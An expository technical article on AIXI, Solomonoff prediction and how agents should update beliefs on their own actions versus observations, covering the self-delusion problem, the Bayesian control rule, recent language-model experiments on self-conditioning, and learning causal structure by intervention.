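# How agents that learn from their own actions plan: interventions, information and planning depth

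## Agents, environments and the AIXI model

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. Such an agent's actions affect both the reward it receives and what it observes next, so what it learns depends on what it does. The mathematical theory of these agents concerns how they should learn from the results of their actions and how far ahead they should plan. Much of this theory developed around AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI combines a general method of prediction with a general method of planning.

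### The loop of action and percept

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a checking module supplies the reward.

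The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the current action and gives the probability of the next percept. It takes the action as an input and assigns it no probability. Leike warns in a footnote that an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

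Most practical work in reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The general theory instead lets the next percept depend on the entire history. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that a complete history occurs at most once in an agent's lifetime, so the agent cannot learn by revisiting the same situation. The theory also allows traps, which are situations that permanently lower the reward the agent can obtain.

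The agent's aim is to collect reward over time. Since an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, Leike multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that the discounts have a finite total. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, all but one per cent of the weight falls on the next 459 steps. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the total discount that remains:

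$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\cdots \,\big|\, h\big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\cdots$$

The division keeps values between 0 and 1 whenever rewards lie between 0 and 1. A companion function, $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. Under geometric discounting each function defines the other:

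$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a),\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)=\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hae)\big]$$

$V$ averages over the actions the policy might take, and $Q$ averages over the percepts that might follow one action. If the agent instead takes the best action at every step, the average over $\pi$ becomes a maximum over actions, and the same equations give the optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

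### Prediction with a mixture

An agent that knew its environment would only have to compute $Q^*$ and pick the action with the highest value. AIXI does not know its environment, and its approach comes from a simpler problem called passive learning, in which a learner observes a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one without influencing the sequence.

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to sequences. It gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, the probability that the hypothesis is true, and predicts with the weighted average, the mixture $\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$. After each symbol $x$, it multiplies every weight by $\nu(x)/\xi(x)$. Hypotheses that gave the symbol more probability than the mixture did gain weight, and those that gave it less lose weight.

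Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it is fair and that it always lands heads, and gives each weight 1/2. The mixture probability of heads is then 3/4. One head raises the weight of "always heads" to 2/3, and ten heads in a row raise it to 1024/1025. A single tail reduces that weight to zero permanently.

The mixture comes to predict well if the true source $\mu$ is on the list. It then gives every sequence at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability, a condition known as dominance or as having a grain of truth. Given this condition, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that, with probability one, the mixture's probabilities for all future events, including those that concern the whole infinite future, approach the true ones.

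Leike bounds the number of wrong guesses a learner makes when the source produces one fixed sequence. Whenever the learner's best guess is wrong, the mixture had given the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below $w_\mu$. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ wrong guesses. For a starting weight of one in a thousand, that is at most nine mistakes over an infinite future.

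All of this depends on having the truth on the list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities, that covers every source a computer program could describe. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

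The sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output on the computer $U$ starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so simple explanations count for more, but every program that fits the data contributes, however long it is. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, is the length of the shortest program for it. The same prior can also be written as a mixture over a class that includes every computable random source, with weights proportional to $2^{-K}$, so it handles noisy data as well as fixed sequences.

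Solomonoff proved that the prior learns quickly, as measured by its total prediction error. For binary data from a computable source $\mu$, the error at each time step is the squared difference between the prior's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Hutter gives the bound on the expected sum of these errors over all time steps as $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, up to an additive constant. Because the sum is finite, the differences tend to zero. However, the choice of universal computer shifts $K$ by a constant, which can be large. Leike also notes that, although mistakes are few, the prior's confidence in a computable sequence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

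### From prediction to AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and write percepts, with the restriction that a percept may depend only on actions the agent has already taken. A program $q$ again has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The mixture's probability for a series of percepts, given a series of actions as input, is the total weight of the programs that would answer those actions with those percepts:

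$$\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The double bar separates what the mixture predicts from what the agent supplies. Hutter then puts this mixture in the place that the true environment would occupy in ordinary planning. For an agent that looks ahead to a final step $m$ and leaves out discounting, the action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

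where the actions and percepts before step $t$ are those of the actual history. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration of AIXI and related agents, describes this kind of nested formula as minimax, the standard method for games such as chess, carried over to environments that involve chance. The opponent's best reply gives way to an average over percepts.

The planning method works with any mixture of environments. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call the general agent AIξ and use the name AIXI only for the case with Solomonoff's weights. A mixture of two environments is enough to show how the formula works.

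Take an agent with two levers and two pulls. Each pull pays 1 or nothing, and the payment is the whole percept. In environment A the left lever pays with probability 0.8 and the right with 0.2. In environment B the figures are the other way round. The agent gives A a weight of 2/3 and B a weight of 1/3, and the formula becomes

$$a_1=\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\,(r_1+r_2)\;\xi(e_1e_2\,\|\,a_1a_2)$$

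It is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the mixture's probability for two percepts, given two pulls. For a payment on the left followed by another payment on the left, it is 2/3 × 0.64 + 1/3 × 0.04 = 0.44. The bracket before it is the total reward on that path, here 2. The sum over $e_2$ adds up reward times probability over the two possible outcomes of the second pull. If the left lever has paid once and the agent pulls it again, the sum is 2 × 0.44 + 1 × 0.16 = 1.04. The eight sums of this kind, with the larger of each pair at the end of its row, are:

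| First pull | First percept | Second pull left | Second pull right | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | pays | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| left | nothing | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| right | pays | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| right | nothing | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The maximum over $a_2$ picks the last column, because the agent will know the first percept before it makes the second pull. The sum over $e_1$ adds the two rows for each first pull, which gives 1.28 for left and 1.08 for right. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the first pull with the larger total, so the agent pulls left.

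The formula includes learning without a separate instruction for it. When the left lever gives no reward, the weight of A falls from 2/3 to 1/3, which makes the right lever the better second pull in that row. The order of the operators matters because it lets the agent choose its second pull after seeing the result of the first. An agent that had to choose both pulls in advance could expect a total reward of at most 1.20, by pulling left twice.

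The probabilities in Solomonoff's prior can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Leike later showed that the nested formula does not correctly maximise expected reward in such cases. He uses the recursive definition of value instead, and calls the change a minor correction. The two versions agree when the probabilities add up to one.

### Three kinds of planner

AIXI is a sequential planner, which means it chooses its next action by optimising over its future actions as well. A myopic agent maximises only the next reward. A one-step planner counts all later reward but optimises only its next action, and predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance.

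Myopic agents and one-step planners both optimise a single action, but they differ in how much reward they count. With the two levers, a myopic agent counts only the first pull, comparing 0.6 for left with 0.4 for right. A one-step planner also counts the second pull, so it needs a self-model, a probability distribution over its own future actions. If its self-model gives each lever an even chance on the second pull, it replaces the maximum in each row of the table with the average and gets 1.10 for left and 0.90 for right. All three agents pull left here, though they calculate different totals. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI, is a one-step planner.

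Hutter uses chess to show why a myopic agent does badly. If the only reward comes from winning, an agent that looks one move ahead has nothing to guide it through most of the game. With a finer reward, such as a count of the pieces on the board, it would still play very badly. The argument is against ignoring later reward, so it does not apply to the one-step planner, which counts later reward in full.

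### An ideal that no computer can run

AIXI is uncomputable. Its weights depend on which programs reproduce the history, and no general procedure can determine this because some programs run for ever without producing the next percept. Leike proved the stronger result that even a procedure that can revise its answer any finite number of times before settling cannot, in general, compute AIXI's actions. Such a procedure can, however, compute the actions of an agent whose value is within any chosen margin of the optimum.

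Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$. Its computation time still grows in proportion to $t\cdot 2^l$, which rules out practical use. Leike regards AIXI as a description of what a strong learning agent does when computational details are set aside, rather than a plan for building one. Results about AIXI are useful in this role because any failure they identify cannot be due to a lack of computing power.

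### Beliefs that decide the data

A weather forecaster with a poor theory still sees tomorrow's weather, which provides evidence against the theory when its predictions are wrong. The convergence theorems for passive prediction rely on the data arriving whatever the learner believes. In AIXI, the agent's beliefs determine its actions, which in turn determine the data it receives. An agent that expects little reward from a lever may not pull it, and then it receives no percept that could correct this belief, unless pulling other levers happens to provide relevant evidence.

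Hutter shows that, along the history that actually unfolds, the probabilities AIXI's mixture assigns to the next percept converge to the true ones. The proof is the same as for passive prediction, with the actions as "pure spectators". But a planner compares possible futures, most of which will never occur. Hutter therefore says that the mixture's convergence does not establish that AIXI's behaviour approaches that of an agent that knows the environment, and that no active agent can have a general guarantee like the loss bounds for prediction.

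The agent updates its weights as in passive prediction, except that it also conditions percept probabilities on the action. After action $a$ and percept $e$, it multiplies the weight of each environment $\nu$ by $\nu(e\mid h,a)/\xi(e\mid h,a)$. The action itself is not evidence about the environment, so after pulling the left lever, the agent changes the probability of environment A only when it sees the payment that follows.

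## The difference between choosing an action and observing one

AIXI learns nothing from its own choice to pull the left lever, but it could learn something from watching an experienced player make the same choice. The two pulls support different inferences because the player's choice may reflect knowledge of which lever pays, while AIXI chose without that knowledge.

### Conditioning and intervening

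Conditioning on an event means updating on it as an observed fact, so that it counts as evidence about whatever may have caused it. An intervention is an action the agent chooses, and it carries no information about hidden causes that did not influence the choice. The usual notation for an intervention, $\mathrm{do}(a)$, comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues explain the difference in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) with Pearl's example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains. A farmer who finds the sprinkler running can therefore infer something about the season, and so about the rain, but learns nothing about the season by turning it on by hand.

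In a causal model, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For season $t$, sprinkler $d$, rain $r$ and slipperiness $s$, the product is $p(t)\,p(d\mid t)\,p(r\mid t)\,p(s\mid d,r)$. Conditioning on $d$ keeps all four factors and rescales the result. Intervening on $d$ deletes the factor $p(d\mid t)$, because the season no longer determines what the sprinkler does, and leaves the other three unchanged.

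The same deletion applies to an agent. Let $\theta$ be a hidden fact, $a$ an action and $e$ the percept that follows. The two posteriors, meaning the probabilities of $\theta$ after the update, are

$$P(\theta\mid a,e)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(e\mid\theta,a)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(a\mid\theta')\,P(e\mid\theta',a)}$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),e)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(e\mid\theta,a)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(e\mid\theta',a)}$$

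The first formula is for conditioning and the second for intervention. They differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability of the action if $\theta$ is true, which the second formula leaves out. Both still include the action in $P(e\mid\theta,a)$, because an agent has to know what it did in order to interpret the result.

### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* what goes wrong when an agent uses the first formula for its own actions. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is opens a box, and a learner builds a model from many such demonstrations. In this version, the demonstrator opens the right box 90 per cent of the time. The demonstrator in the original puzzle is always right, but the same problem occurs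 with a fallible one.

The learner's model works well for prediction. Before the demonstrator moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. If the demonstrator opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

Now the learner has to pick a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the demonstrator by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. If it conditions on this pick, the same calculation makes it 90 per cent sure that the prize is in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been 90 per cent sure of box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Treating the pick as an intervention drops the factors 0.9 and 0.1 and leaves the probability at 50 per cent, which is correct because a coin toss carries no information about where the prize is.

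If the learner then looks into box 1 and clearly sees a frog, both updates conclude that the prize is in box 2. The error lasts longer when the percept is ambiguous. Suppose the light is poor, so that the learner's impression of the contents is right only 70 per cent of the time, and it seems to see a frog:

| Stage | Probability of a prize in box 1, conditioning on the pick | Probability of a prize in box 1, treating the pick as an intervention |
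|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | 50% | 50% |
| After picking box 1 | 90% | 50% |
| After seeming to see a frog there | 79% | 30% |

The problem comes from a hidden common cause, or confounder. The prize's location influences both which box the demonstrator chooses and what that box contains, so the demonstrator's choice is good evidence of the contents. The location does not influence the learner's own choice, so that choice provides no such evidence.

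Without a hidden common cause, the two updates agree. If someone tells the learner where the prize is before it picks, its pick gives no further information about the location, and both updates predict the same contents. They also agree if neither the demonstrator nor the learner knows the location, because $P(a\mid\theta)$ is then 1/2 for both locations and cancels out of the first formula.

The correct update also depends on whether the pick causes the prize's location. If an assistant puts the prize in the learner's box after the learner picks it, the pick determines the location, so even $\mathrm{do}(a)$ makes the learner certain where the prize is. An agent therefore needs to know the causal structure, or learn it by experiment, before it can work out the effect of an intervention.

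Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount sensations the body itself produces. Some researchers think this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

### Sequence models that act on their own predictions

A sequence model gives the probability of the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are sequence models whose items are tokens (words or pieces of words). By 2021 researchers were also applying sequence models to control, and they commonly attributed the models' failures to not understanding the effects of their actions. Ortega and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, traced the failures to how the models update their beliefs on their own actions.

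One method first trains a model on records of demonstrators at work. The model then predicts the demonstrator's next action, takes that action itself, adds it to the record and predicts again. The record does not mark whether a demonstrator or the model took each action, so the model conditions on all of them in the same way.

A simulation with five levers illustrates the result. The best lever pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. The demonstrator pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each other lever 10 per cent of the time. A learner copying this demonstrator first pulls lever 3 and receives nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability that lever 3 is best falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If it instead conditions on the pull, it also counts the pull as evidence, because a demonstrator is six times as likely to pull lever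 3 when that lever is best. The missing payment is only three times as likely when lever 3 is not the best, so the probability rises to 33 per cent even though the pull failed.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Two of the three learners that conditioned on their own pulls settled on a wrong lever. One of those two pulled lever 3 nineteen times, received five payments and never tried the best lever. All three learners that treated their pulls as interventions were mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

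These runs are more regular than the stated probabilities imply. A learner copying this demonstrator should never pull any lever with a probability above 60 per cent, yet one run contains eighteen pulls of the same lever in a row. That would happen at most about once in ten thousand attempts, so the simulation may have used other settings. The calculation for a single pull does not depend on the runs and is enough to show the mechanism.

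In a conversation, the user's words are evidence about what the user knows or wants, while the model's own words are actions. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the confusion between evidence and actions with an invented exchange in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, saying that the menu has tacos, and each time the assistant agrees and then goes back to cheeseburgers. In their analysis, the assistant treats its own first answer as evidence about the menu. They add that retraining a model on its own text would only confirm its existing biases.

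The same error affects goal-conditioned planning, in which an agent conditions its model on a desired outcome and then takes the actions the model predicts. Choosing a goal is also an action, but this method treats the goal as something the agent has observed. For example, conditioning on a high final score makes easy versions of a task seem more likely, although wanting a high score does not make the task easier.

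### Training with two kinds of error signal

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose changes the training so that the model learns to treat its own actions as interventions. It uses two signals, both of which penalise the model for giving a low probability to something:

- **Factual teaching** applies to observations. The model predicts the next observation, the environment produces one, and the penalty depends on the probability that the model gave it.
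- **Counterfactual teaching** applies to actions. The model predicts what the demonstrator would do, then samples an action of its own and takes it. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what it would have done at that point. The penalty depends on the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's action, whatever the model itself did.

The box example shows why this works. Suppose each episode has two picks, and both boxes stay shut until the end. In recorded demonstrations, a demonstrator who picks box 1 first is likely to know that the prize is there, and picks it again 82 per cent of the time. A model trained on these records learns to predict 82 per cent, even after its own first pick. Under counterfactual teaching, the model makes the first pick without knowing where the prize is, so its pick carries no information about the prize's location. When it picks box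 1, the prize is there only half the time, and the demonstrator's advice for the second pick is evenly split. The model therefore learns to predict 50 per cent after its own pick.

This training needs a demonstrator who is available throughout and knows the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from a fixed set of recordings. When the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording cannot show what would have followed the model's action. Switching to another recording that contains that action does not help, because the hidden facts may be different there. More recordings or a more capable model therefore would not remove the bias.

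According to the 2021 paper, the problem matters little in practice if the observations reveal most of what is hidden, because the two updates then give nearly the same answer. The difference is large when observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones. The paper does not test a trained language model, so its claims about such models rest on the analysis.

### Evidence from language models in 2025 and 2026

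Later experiments found behaviour that resembles self-delusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total do not explain the drop in accuracy.

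Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model continues an error-filled history with more errors because it was trained to predict likely text. In the terms of the 2021 analysis, the hidden cause would be the writer's reliability, since frequent mistakes in human text suggest a careless author. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so the length of the history has a separate effect.

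Larger models showed the effect too, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats both findings in its review of earlier work. Its own experiments used a simpler task, in which the model kept a written counter and added one at each step. The counter stayed accurate, unlike the earlier running total.

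A second experiment, on confidence, comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to give a final answer. The second prompt showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. Some prompts also included advice from a supposed second model. In the main tests, on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible.

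Seeing its own answer made a model more confident in that answer, even though it provided no new information about the city. A learner makes the same mistake when it becomes surer of a box after picking it. Kumaran and colleagues also found the bias in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Since o1-preview also reasons before it answers, such reasoning does not seem to remove every form of the problem. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, which self-delusion does not explain.

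These experiments suggest that the error persisted, at least partly, in some language models of 2024 and 2025. The evidence is indirect, because one experiment was designed to measure how reliably models carry out long tasks and the other how models revise their confidence. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text could produce similar results even if the model inferred nothing about a hidden cause.

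### The Bayesian control rule

The corrected update predates the work on language models. Ortega and Braun (2009) introduced it in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, with the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then generates simulated data from it. She would not update the model on the simulated data, because they only reflect what the model already contains. If the source of the real data reads her simulation and responds to it, she has to take into account what she sent to interpret the response, but she still learns nothing about the source from sending the simulation.

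The rule applies to a designer who has a list of possible environments and, for each one, a policy that works well there. The designer wants a single agent that stays as close as possible to the right policy, whichever environment turns out to be real. Ortega and Braun measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the agent's past actions count as ordinary data, the solution is a mixture that updates on its own actions. If they count as interventions, the solution is the Bayesian control rule:

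$$w_m(h)=\frac{w_m\prod_{k}P(e_k\mid m,h_k,a_k)}{\sum_{m'}w_{m'}\prod_{k}P(e_k\mid m',h_k,a_k)},\qquad P(a\mid h)=\sum_m w_m(h)\,P(a\mid m,h)$$

Here $m$ stands for an environment together with its policy, and $h_k$ is the history before step $k$. The first formula updates the weights using only the probabilities of percepts. The second mixes the policies according to those weights. In practice, the agent can draw one $m$ at random according to the weights and follow its policy, which is called Thompson sampling.

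In the AIXI example with two levers, environment A, where the left lever is better, has a weight of 2/3, and environment B has a weight of 1/3. The policy for A pulls left and the policy for B pulls right, so the control rule pulls left with probability 2/3. If it pulls left and receives nothing, the weight of A falls to 1/3. An agent that also conditions on its own pull becomes certain of A as soon as it pulls left, because the policy for B never pulls left. No later percept can then make it less certain.

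Over two pulls, the expected total reward is 1.07 for the agent that conditions on its own actions, 1.16 for the control rule and 1.28 for the planner that maximises expected reward. The control rule avoids self-delusion but does not plan optimally, because it samples a policy instead of comparing the consequences of each action. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, state that their problem differs from the usual problem of maximising expected reward.

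The 2009 paper includes a simulation with two possible modes of behaviour. In each mode, the policy takes its preferred action 90 per cent of the time, while the environment produces its typical observation only 60 per cent of the time. An agent that conditioned on its own actions sometimes settled on the wrong mode, while the control rule always found the right one. This design makes self-delusion especially easy, because conditioning on an action changes the odds between the modes by a factor of 9, while conditioning on an observation changes them by a factor of only 1.5.

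Ortega and Braun also prove that the control rule converges to the right policy under two conditions. The first, boundedness, is related to ergodicity, which roughly means that early events do not permanently limit what the agent can experience later. Environments with traps can violate it. The second, consistency, requires hypotheses that the agent cannot tell apart to share a policy.

### A universal version

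Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, a technical report published in March 2026 with Pedro Ortega as its only author, extends the rule to a list of hypotheses like Solomonoff's. Each hypothesis $p$ is a program that generates whole histories, so it gives probabilities $\nu_p$ to actions as well as percepts. Ortega calls the updated weights the intervention posterior. Taking an action leaves them unchanged, and the percept $e$ that follows changes them by

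$$w(p\mid h\,\hat a\,e)=\frac{\nu_p(e\mid h,a)\,w(p\mid h)}{\sum_q \nu_q(e\mid h,a)\,w(q\mid h)}$$

where the hat marks the action as an intervention. Suppose that two programs agree about every percept, but one expects the agent to pull left 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Conditioning on a single left pull would make the first program nine times as probable as the second, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. Under the intervention posterior, their relative weights stay the same.

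This makes imitation difficult, because the agent never finds out which way of acting is right if no percept can distinguish the two programs. The original control rule avoids this by attaching a suitable policy to each environment in advance. Ortega instead lets the world sometimes show the agent what to do. Whenever an action is due, a random draw decides whether the world or the agent writes it, and the actions written by the world give the agent evidence. The agent cannot predict the draw, so the examples it sees are representative of the cases in which it must act.

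Under these conditions, Ortega proves a bound on how far the agent departs from what the world would have written in its place. If $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions at the agent's $t$-th turn, then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t]\le r\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world and $r$ is the largest possible ratio between the agent's chance of writing and the world's. When there is always exactly one right action, the expected number of mistakes is also at most this bound. With a fair coin and a starting weight of one in a thousand, the agent makes fewer than seven mistakes on average over an infinite future. If it has to write nine times out of ten, the bound rises to about 62, because it sees fewer examples for each action it must take.

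The guarantee fails if the draw depends on the hidden continuation, or if the agent can tell beforehand which kind of turn is coming. Even when the guarantee holds, it shows only that the agent imitates well. Ortega says the result does not establish that the agent earns optimal reward or is safe.

### Actions as inputs to AIXI's hypotheses

AIXI uses the same update without a special rule. Its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign them no probability, so there is no factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ to delete. Its weights after a history follow the control rule's formula, with environments in place of $m$. Ortega and colleagues point out more generally that reinforcement learning yields the correct posterior because it treats an action as an index that selects a distribution over percepts.

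AIXI can still learn from a demonstrator. If it watches someone open box 1, that act is part of a percept and can add weight to a hypothesis in which the demonstrator knows where the prize is. But Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". When AIXI opens box 1 itself, the weights of its hypotheses change only after it sees the contents.

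The rule assumes that the history accounts for any connection between the hidden facts and the agent's choice. If the way an agent makes decisions is correlated with its environment, its action can be evidence about that environment, and hypotheses that take actions only as inputs cannot represent this.

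## What can be learned by acting that cannot be learned by watching

AIXI changes its weights only when it sees the effects of its actions, but an observer can see effects too. Acting adds most to what can be learned by watching when several explanations predict the same observations but different results from an intervention. A single intervention may then show which explanation is right, which no amount of watching could do.

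### Causal structures that look the same

Suppose two coins, X and Y, always match, and each shows 1 half the time and 0 half the time. One explanation is that X lands at random and some mechanism makes Y copy it. The other is that Y lands at random and X copies it. Both explanations give a probability of 1/2 to two 1s and 1/2 to two 0s, so an observer who finds them equally likely at the start will still find them equally likely after a million tosses.

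This is consistent with the convergence theorems for passive learning, which guarantee good predictions of what the observer will see. The observer's predictions are right from the first toss. The two explanations make different predictions only about what would happen if someone set one of the coins by hand.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows when this problem arises. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Two graphs are compatible with the same observations if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. A collider is a place where two causes with no link between them point to the same effect. The graph of the two coins has one link and no collider, so observations can't determine the link's direction.

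With more variables, watching can sometimes reveal which way causation runs. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but each is more likely when an alarm goes off. If there are no hidden causes, the causal arrows must point to the alarm, because any other arrangement of the two links would normally make burglaries and earthquakes correlated.

In general, though, observations leave some causal questions open. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of causal knowledge in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*: seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They proved that for almost all causal models, complete knowledge at one level does not determine the answers at the next, where "almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all models.

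*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that, without causal assumptions, the probabilities of observations never determine the effects of all interventions. These assumptions can be ordinary. For example, an observer who knows that X always happens before Y can rule out that Y causes X.

### Measuring what an experiment reveals

Now suppose that an agent sets X to 1 itself. If X causes Y, then Y will be 1. If Y causes X, then Y is still random, because the agent has overridden only the mechanism that normally sets X. Seeing Y = 0 therefore proves that Y causes X. Seeing Y = 1 is twice as likely if X causes Y, so it raises the probability that X causes Y from 1/2 to 2/3.

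An agent can work out before acting how much it should expect to learn. The expected information gain of an action $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu\,\|\,\xi\big)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\xi$ is the mixture, and $w_\nu$ is the current weight of hypothesis $\nu$, after the history so far but before the new percept. For each hypothesis, the formula measures how far its prediction lies from the mixture's prediction, and then it averages these distances by weight. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. For setting X to 1, the calculation is:

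| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of Y = 1 | Probability of Y = 0 | Divergence from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 bits |
| Y causes X | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.21 bits |
| Mixture | | 3/4 | 1/4 | |

The average of the two divergences is about 0.31 bits. If the agent only watches, both hypotheses make the same prediction as the mixture, so every logarithm is zero and the expected gain is 0 bits.

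Aslanides and colleagues define information gain as the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The agent begins with 1 bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the time it sees Y = 0 and has no uncertainty left. The rest of the time it is left with odds of two to one, or 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The expected fall is again 0.31 bits. The two calculations agree because the ratio inside the logarithm, $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, is the factor by which the percept changes the weight of $\nu$.

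Information in this sense differs from surprise. An observer of the coins cannot predict whether the next toss will show 1s or 0s, so each toss resolves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome but none about the cause. Aslanides gives the example of a source of pure noise, which always stays unpredictable but leaves the agent's weights unchanged.

The agent also has to record its own actions. If it recorded only the values of the two coins, and not the fact that it had set X itself, it would learn nothing from seeing two 1s. Seeing X = 1 and Y = 0 would be worse, because both hypotheses give that combination a probability of zero when nobody interferes.

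Repeating the experiment quickly settles the question. When the agent controls X, it only has to distinguish a coin that always shows 1 from a fair one. If it sets X ten times and Y is 1 each time, the probability that Y causes X is 1 in 1,025. Some actions, such as unlocking the box that contains the coins, reveal nothing themselves but make a revealing action possible later. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) therefore also computes the expected gain of "expeditions" of several steps.

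### Bayesian causal induction

*Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) analyses a noisier version of the coin problem. A device has a green light, a red light, and a switch that can force the green light on or off. Either the green light causes the red or the red causes the green. Whichever light is the cause is on half the time, and the other light matches it three times out of four.

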